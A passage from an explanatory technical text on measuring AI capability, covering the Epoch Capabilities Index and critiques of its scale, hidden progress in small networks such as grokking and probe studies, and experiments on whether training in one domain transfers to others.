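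Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but the models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

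On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has 2.65. In their data, which start in 2023, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### The order of the models and the gaps between them

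In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that people read too much into charts of these numbers. He accepts the order of the models as fairly secure, since a model that beats another on most tests is probably better at what they test, but he doubts the distances between their scores. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the assumed S-curve and that nobody has measured it.

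How much capability a higher score represents depends on the curve relating scores to capability. With a logistic curve and a benchmark slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 units of capability, and raising it from 88% to 98% corresponds to 1.9. If the relationship were a straight line, the two gains would be equal. The scores alone do not show which is right. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100% fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did.

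The choice of curve matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. Changing GPT-6 Astra's harness raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. On a logistic curve, that is a slightly larger step than the one from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Astra's 62.7%, though most people would say the step between the two models was larger. Epoch AI limits the influence of such extreme scores, for instance by admitting a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but the spacing between models still depends on the curve.

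The index also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Lewis sees little reason to believe this. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

His most serious worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that distinguish between current models, so they write new ones as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks that "get created and solved with clockwork regularity". From 2024 on, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to release "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models would then rise faster on the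 index partly because the index had begun to give more weight to what they were good at. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Nobody disputes the order of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, but people's impressions of the gaps between them don't settle whether general capability can be put on one scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units on their original scale, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1 unit. Many users thought the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later jump felt smaller because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that their estimates for early models are less reliable.

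### Why a single number predicts so much

The index is more than a summary of the scores that went into it, because it also predicts models' time horizons, which were not used to fit it. A model's time horizon, as estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

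The estimated rate of progress is stable as well. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. They also compared benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with those the companies do not report. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is about a fifth of a year's progress, but chance could explain the difference.

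These are good answers to the charge that the index is an arbitrary mixture, but weaker ones to Lewis's argument about changing benchmarks. Dropping benchmarks at random leaves roughly the same mix of old and new, so it would not remove a bias that comes from the new ones. Lewis thinks METR's tests have a similar problem, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures could agree partly because they share a distortion.

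One number works so well because language models are similar kinds of network that learn from much the same text, and a company that adds computation and better data usually improves many skills together. The sample also runs from weak early models to strong recent ones. In a group of children aged six to sixteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all rise with age, and one number would predict all three fairly well, but that would not mean a single ability lay behind them. A good fit therefore shows that skills have improved together so far, but they may not always do so, and the same number may not suit systems built in another way.

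A single scale does not fully fit even language models. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second pattern besides the general one. This pattern, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, and it is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

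### Rankings, accelerations and multiples

The index is reliable for broad rankings. A model 20 points ahead of another will very probably beat it on most of the benchmarks that can separate them. Close rankings are less reliable. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the average rate, and a few new benchmarks or a better harness could reorder them. A general ranking is also a poor measure of a particular skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, the same problem as with Deep Blue. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

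Claims that progress has sped up are less well supported, because they compare distances in one part of the scale with distances in another. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose slope could change once, the best fit had the slope rising in spring 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold their method uses to detect one. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

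Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a stronger case by comparing how well different curves predict data not used to fit them, on four measures. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed an acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed none. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Lewis suggests instead that WeirdML stayed the same test throughout, so it had no join between different tests where an apparent acceleration could arise. Running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that spans their whole range of ability would help decide between these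 explanations. For now, the evidence for an acceleration is strongest in mathematics and programming, which is where Epoch AI itself places it.

The index can't support a statement that one model is "twice as capable" as another, because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's 150 is 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81, which is 46% more. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so by that conversion a gap of 20 points is a factor of 16. The same progress can therefore look gradual or explosive depending on the scale. Someone can at least check the claim that a model "can do tasks 16 times as long", provided whoever makes it specifies the tasks and how often the model must succeed.

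## Small networks that make progress while their scores stay flat

A network can change internally in ways that will later let it solve a task while its test scores stay flat, so a scale built from those scores misses the change. Researchers call such change *hidden progress*. They have studied it mostly in small networks on artificial problems, where they know what a solution looks like and can search a half-trained network for parts of it. The idea goes back to two experiments from 2022 and 2023, one on a puzzle about bits and one on addition.

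### Three relevant bits out of fifty

In the *sparse parity* problem, a network receives a random string of bits, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of a few of them. With three relevant bits, the answer is −1 if one or three of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. The input doesn't indicate which bits matter, and there are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50.

A learner that has found only two of the three relevant bits still gets half its answers wrong, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The learner therefore can't use its score to find the relevant bits one at a time.

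In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen small network designs on strings of up to 30 bits, two to four of which were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every version of the task in at least a fifth of attempts. For most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

The network does not seem to find the right set by blind luck, though luck could produce such a curve. If it did, some runs should succeed almost immediately, and in a million runs none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which random examples it saw.

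Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change each weight to reduce the loss. For example, a single neuron might start with the same weight on each of five bits, two of them relevant. Averaged over all 32 strings, their formula for the gradient gives an increase of 0.1875 for the two relevant weights and a decrease of 0.0625 for the other three, before multiplying by the learning rate. One neuron of this kind can't compute the answer, but its weights already show which bits matter.

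The difference in size between the two pushes, 0.125 here, is called the *Fourier gap*. It shrinks as strings get longer. For 50 bits with three relevant ones, it is on the order of 1/50, so the network needs thousands of examples before the signal stands out from the noise. Barak and colleagues found that the gap tends to grow during training, which their theory does not explain. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. This measure looked different when they trained a network on pure noise.

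In one idealised network, the error provably stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time when the strings are long enough. The plateau depends on more than the task, since in two of the wider designs, which used an unusual activation function, the error fell steadily from the start.

### Addition on a clock

When Barak and colleagues trained a network many times over on a limited set of examples, they saw *grokking*, in which a network gets its training examples right early on but does well on new ones only much later. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing before it did well on new examples.

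The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of a language model, trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

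Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It stores the point as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the two points with school trigonometry, for example cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
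4. It repeats this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because a single value of *k* barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. The five waves peak together only at the right answer. To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

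They then used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when these frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the method for examples it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
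|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had thus built its general method before the test loss dropped. In the third phase, it lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly pulls all the weights towards zero, because the trigonometric method works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. When they gave a network enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

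Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated these two measures during the run. They say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes later work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed it.

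### Carries before sums

Grokking depends on memorisation, and a network that sees each example only once has little chance to memorise. Naidu, Wang and colleagues found hidden progress in such networks too, in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025). They trained small transformers, with at most one pass through the training data, on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the shortest path through a network of points, and choosing the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time.

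For each computing budget, they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the one with the lowest loss. On six of the ten tasks, this lowest loss had a clear transition as the budget grew. On four of the six, including addition, it hardly changed over a wide range of budgets and then fell almost to zero. On multiplication and breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points, it declined slowly and then steeply. Similar transitions appeared within single training runs. The transitions also depended on problem size. One task had no slow phase in its shortest version but developed one as the inputs got longer.

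This plateau is harder to attribute to the scoring method than the jumps in exact-match accuracy are, because the loss itself is flat. The loss already gives partial credit, so scoring the same answers more leniently would not remove the plateau.

To see what was happening during the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues used *probes*. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For addition, they trained probes to read the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column overflows. They used 10,000 examples to train each probe and 1,000 others to test it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

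The probes could detect carries before the loss fell, particularly those for the first few columns. Naidu and colleagues call such information a "quiet feature". They found others in multiplication, breadth-first search and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

They next removed the features to see whether the networks needed them. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and they shifted the activations along that direction until the probe could no longer tell 0 from 1. Removing the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.031, whereas removing a random direction gave a loss of 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

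The increase is 40-million-fold mostly because the original loss was so close to zero. A loss of 0.031 still means a probability of about 97% for the right bit, while guessing would give a loss of 0.69. The network could evidently still do most of the addition, perhaps because it also represented the carry in a form that the probe had not detected.

Other features gave mixed results. The networks also stored the next bit of the first number, which they would need for the next column. Removing that bit had no effect in 16-bit addition, but in 32-bit addition it raised the loss to 0.79, which is worse than guessing. In breadth-first search, removing the queue of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128, while removing a random direction raised it only to 0.005.

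These tests used networks that had already learned the task, as their low starting losses show. The results are evidence that the trained network uses the carry, but not that it did so before its loss fell or that learning the carry caused the fall. Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features became harder to read again after the transition. The networks may have replaced these features with other representations, so learning the task may involve more than accumulating parts.

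### A small blue circle

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) got half-trained networks to produce the right output, which is more direct evidence of a capability than a probe can give. They used an image generator much like the one in the earlier study by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, which took numbers for a shape's colour and size as input. They trained it on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw a small blue circle.

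Park and colleagues used two classifiers to judge the colour and size of each picture, and plotted the two results against each other as training went on, in what they call *concept space*. At first the pictures moved towards a familiar combination, such as a large blue circle when the target was a small blue one. Then the path turned sharply towards the right combination, although the pictures were still wrong.

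Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already combine colour and size at the turn but did not yet respond properly to its instructions. They tested this by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue" inside the network and, separately, by asking for a stronger blue. Both methods reliably produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced them after about 8,000 steps and others never did.

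The same interventions failed before the turn, so something in the network must have changed, and the researchers did not simply supply the missing ability themselves by adding "blue". In another test that supports their account, they took the part that processes the instructions from a fully trained network and put it into earlier versions of the same network. Those versions began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other two methods.

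The result partly held for photographs of celebrities. The training data contained no women with hats, and ordinary prompts for that combination failed throughout 2 million steps. But with changes to the network's internal state, accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps.

Asking for a stronger blue only changes the input, so better elicitation would have revealed the capability here without anyone looking inside the network. The study also differs from the work on grokking in that the hidden ability itself appeared suddenly. Looking inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual curve to extrapolate.

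### A signal slightly above chance

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, August 2026) shows how little an internal signal may mean under stricter controls. Lam-Muir trained a 30-million-parameter network that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. It learned to follow chains of relations in an invented world, such as the two-step question "the teacher of the neighbour of X". There were 40 possible answers. The network moved on to longer chains once it got more than 95% of new questions right.

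The version of the network that received questions as abstract symbols needed 70 epochs to master three-step questions, while the version that received them as English-like sentences needed 13,055. The verbal version then mastered four-step questions in only eight more epochs. During the three-step stage, it had never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step test questions correctly, and at the end it answered none correctly.

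The sequence of events doesn't show what the network had learned by the end of the long stage or whether it reused any of it, so Lam-Muir does not conclude that the four-step skill had been growing unseen all that time.

The internal evidence is more modest. Lam-Muir used a score meant to respond to a question's content and not just its grammatical form. A control for form gave 88.5, and Lam-Muir had decided in advance that the score would have to exceed 89.5. The score reached 93.25 when the network was getting only 2.5% of new two-step questions right, the same as guessing.

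Separate probes predicted the final answer from the network's activations on questions it could not yet answer. In the verbal version, they were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for probes on an untrained network and 4.8% for guessing from answer frequencies alone. Lam-Muir's statistical test found that the result was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.013), but it compared the probes with shuffled answers rather than the 4.8% baseline. The result was clearer in the symbolic version, where the probes were right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and frequency-based guessing.

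Lam-Muir's experiment could not determine whether this signal grew during training. The probes covered only questions that the network still got wrong, so questions dropped out as the network learned them. Testing only the pupils in a class who have not yet passed has the same problem, because their average can fall while every pupil improves. Lam-Muir found no fixed set of questions that covered all 40 answers across even two successive checkpoints (saved copies of the network), and so did not report a curve of the signal over training.

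The paper concludes only that a network can contain weak information about an answer before it gives that answer. The paper does not claim that the network had already worked out the answer or was using the information.

### What a probe can show

A network can contain information that it never uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a reason to run further tests, not as an explanation of what the network does.

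The probe may also compute the answer itself. A sufficiently flexible probe could easily work out whether two bits differ, even if the network had only copied its input. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum, could not do this from the two bits alone. This is one reason to prefer simple probes, and Naidu and colleagues and Lam-Muir both used linear ones.

Researchers can check for this problem with a control task, in which they assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe scores 90% on the real property and 85% on the random labels, most of its success may come from its own ability to fit patterns. If it scores only 50% on the random labels, its success on the real property more likely comes from the network's activations.

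Removing the information and checking whether the output changes is a stronger test, but either result can mislead. The output may change because the removal damaged other information stored nearby. If the output does not change, the network may have a second copy or another way to compute the answer, so the null result for 16-bit addition does not prove that the network ignored the first number's next bit.

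Cleanly removing a feature from a finished network still doesn't show whether the feature's appearance caused the improvement. To test that, researchers have to change the training. Barez and colleagues describe such an experiment by Olsson and colleagues on *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. For example, after "A B C A B", they help the model predict "C". Induction heads form during a short stretch of training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make the mechanism easier to build, one-layer models gained an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

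### Looking without knowing the answer

Most of these measures depended on knowing the solution. Calculating the Fourier gap requires knowing the relevant bits, calculating restricted loss requires knowing the finished network's frequencies, and Naidu and colleagues knew to look for carries because people use carries to add. Barak and colleagues' measure of weight movement is an exception, since calculating it doesn't require knowing which bits matter, but they expected it to track progress because of a theory of that particular task. The experiments show that these capabilities could have been detected before the scores improved, at least for a network that already exists and a solution that someone understands. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could detect an unfamiliar capability in time.

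Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times under strong weight decay, while large language models learn from vast amounts of text. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical results of grokking studies carry over to large-scale training.

Researchers have found similar patterns in language models, though. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which parts of a model that track grammatical relations formed before its score on a grammar test rose, and suppressing those parts delayed the rise. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge. But in nearly all such work, researchers find the mechanism in the finished model and only then trace it back through saved checkpoints.

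One measure, the *local learning coefficient*, estimates roughly how freely a network's parameters can vary without making the loss much worse. Researchers can compute it without first identifying the mechanism. In transformers, its curve changes direction at about the time that known structures form. So far, researchers have matched these changes to known events only afterwards, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the measure to predict a transition.

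Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, search for transitions without deciding beforehand which skills to look for. Their method, POLCA, splits each example's changes in loss by the directions in which the network's parameters are moving, then groups examples whose losses change together. On arithmetic and English text, it found groups that match recognisable skills, which the network learned at particular moments while the overall loss curve was smooth.

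Progress hidden by averaging is different from the quiet features. If a model learns a thousand skills suddenly but at different times, the average loss falls smoothly, while measuring one skill separately would show its jump. In Naidu and colleagues' addition task, the loss on the task itself was flat, so splitting the average into skills would not obviously have helped. Researchers can use POLCA to identify which skills to examine, but it detects breakthroughs from changes in the loss, so it won't necessarily find one before the skill begins to show.

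*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) applies the idea to OLMoE, an open language model, and aims to track the shift from memorising to generalising without a test set. It compares the model's behaviour on 10,000 samples of its training text per subject area with its results on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. But the analysis focuses on samples that the model began to answer correctly and kept answering correctly before training ended, and someone monitoring an unfinished run would not know which samples those were.

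## Experiments on learning that carries over to another domain

Researchers can sometimes detect hidden learning by measuring how fast a learner picks up something new, without examining its internals. Harry Harlow did this with rhesus monkeys in 1949. In each of 344 problems, a monkey chose between the same two objects for several trials, with food under one of them. Each new problem used a new pair.

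Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that on the first eight problems monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials, about what guessing would give. On the last 112 problems they were right more than 90% of the time. Harlow called what they had acquired a "learning set", which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*).

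We can see this learning clearly only in how quickly a monkey solves a series of new problems. Nothing indicates where the food is before the first choice on a new problem, so even an expert monkey gets it right only half the time. The second choice on any one problem is only slightly better evidence, because an expert is less than twice as likely as a beginner to get it right.

Medin argued that the monkeys could have improved by generalising what they had learned about expected rewards from one problem's objects to the next, without learning an abstract rule such as staying with an object that had food and otherwise switching. The kind of practice also mattered. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on six problems, and they then learned new ones about as slowly as untrained monkeys. Other monkeys practised on every pairing of four objects, with each object sometimes the right choice and sometimes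 the wrong one, and did very well on new problems straight away. High scores on familiar problems are therefore poor evidence that learning will carry over to new ones.

### Measuring transfer in data

For neural networks, the amount of training data can take the place of Harlow's trials. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on ordinary text (*pretraining*), then trained them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset of Python code (*fine-tuning*). They also trained models of the same sizes on Python from scratch. The *effective data transferred* is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss as the pretrained one.

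When Python data was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

*D_T* = *k* × *D_F*^α × *N*^β

- *D_T* is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- *D_F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- *k*, α and β are constants. For transfer from text to Python, they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

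For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. That is how much more Python a model that had never seen ordinary text would have needed to do as well, about 475 times what the pretrained model received. Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio nearer 1,000 for a model like this one, so the formula can be off by a factor of two in a particular case.

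With ten times as much Python, *D_T* rises by only about half, and the ratio of *D_T* to the amount of Python falls from 475 to 72. With ten times as many parameters, *D_T* rises 2.4-fold, so larger models gain more from the same pretraining. Replacing half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages raises *D_T* in the example to about 545 million characters.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. When Python training data was plentiful, the smallest models did better if they were trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this harm from pretraining "ossification". They tested only Python as the target and did not explore whether better training settings would have prevented the harm.

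Their formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a later formula that does:

loss = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *E* is the loss that no amount of data can remove, *G* is the "transfer gap", and *A*, α and β are fitted constants. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but does not change *G*, so if *G* is large, only more data from the target domain will help much.

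Effective data measures part of what Chollet means by efficient skill acquisition, and it can reveal an advantage that the model's loss on ordinary text does not. But measuring it requires choosing a target, collecting data for it and training a second set of models from scratch.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Since 2025, many studies have used fewer resources by training a model in only one subject and testing it in others. Mathematics is a popular training subject because a program can check the answers.

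In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 maths problems in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Both methods greatly improved its maths. The RL model also improved on all eight benchmarks outside maths, while the SFT model got worse on six of them.

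Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and the same collection of problems, and got a more mixed result. These are the scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues: before | SFT | RL | Cheng and colleagues: before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
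| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

In the repeat, RL still helped with science, programming and planning, but it made the model worse at following instructions and recognising false statements. The two teams' results differ most on planning before any maths training, where one team reported a score of 10.7 and the other 54.3. Both tested the same model, so the difference must come from how they ran or scored the test. With the higher starting score, RL's apparent gain in planning falls from 55 points to 12.

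That one starting score also has a large effect on the "Transferability Index" that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer. The index divides the average percentage improvement on other benchmarks by the average percentage improvement in maths, and multiplies by 100. A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is an improvement of 511%, while the RL model's next largest improvement on the other reasoning tasks is 37%. If the starting score were 54.3 instead of 10.7, the model's index for those tasks would be about 14 instead of about 80.

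Dividing by the improvement in maths can also inflate the index when that improvement is small. One SFT model, which imitated solutions written without a long reasoning stage, raised its maths average by less than five points. Its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, far above the RL model's, largely because of this small gain.

The effect of maths training also depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same RL training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. Gemma's score for using software tools rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

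### Which subjects help each other

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after RL. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in others. These models differed in more than their training subjects, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-based reasoning, with 40,000 problems each. Maths training helped with code, but training in either maths or code lowered scores on a set of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The researchers think transfer depends on whether two subjects use similar patterns of reasoning.

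Even within coding, the effect of training on another domain can differ between tests. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on writing short programs. Its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. A study with only one of these tests would have concluded that maths training either helps or harms programming, depending on which test it used.

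Developers also mix code into pretraining, partly in the hope of improving general reasoning. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates that the best share of code for natural-language reasoning is about 15–25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examined models trained with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among the billion-parameter models, those with more code tended to score lower on tests of physical common sense (a correlation of −0.94 on one of them) and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Correlations across only three levels of code are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, an average over common-sense tests would partly hide it.

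### New skill or better use of an old one

A model may score better in a second subject because it has learned something useful there, or because it has become better at showing what it could already do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, give reasons to suspect the second explanation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects: maths, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems asked who in a group always tells the truth and who always lies. Training on logic raised the MATH500 score by 24 points, compared with 26 for training on maths. Maths training raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised it to 98%.

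Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of maths but few logic puzzles in pretraining, and that almost any RL could activate its knowledge of maths. If so, much of the apparent transfer to maths comes from drawing out ability the model already had.

Some of the transfer may be even more superficial. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the model started at about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give an answer in a form the scorer accepted. Maths training raised the score to 20%, which is still below chance, so the increase is weak evidence of scientific reasoning. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in a model trained on code, which often answered other questions in formats the scorer could not read.

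*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that a model trained with RL learned to solve a reasoning task and also improved on other tasks. In a control experiment, other copies of the model received the same kind of training, but with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. Their accuracy on the training task stayed close to the original 34%, and they did not improve on the other tasks. In this case, practice at answering was not enough for transfer, which seems to have required learning to solve the task.

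Cheng and colleagues propose that RL changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has, which would explain both gains and losses on new tasks. Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%, and maths training leaves it with only A and B, in the same proportions. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) on a new task that only B can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only C can solve. This example is a limiting case of their theory and assumes that the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly.

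Their data partly fit this account. On 240 questions, RL reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or had only been rare before training.

### Imitation and reward

The early results led many researchers to say that RL generalises while SFT memorises. Later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from how long the models trained and what they trained on.

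Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the poor transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked maths solutions for one epoch, then trained it for eight. On several benchmarks outside maths, scores fell early in training and later rose above their starting point. By the end, GPQA had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. A researcher who stopped early would have reported that imitation damages other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained the SFT model in their repeat for only 1.5 epochs, which may explain some of its very low scores.

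The choice of solutions to imitate also matters. Ren and colleagues trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its GPQA score rose to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. They suggest the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models given the same kind of training tended to copy the length of the solutions without benefiting.

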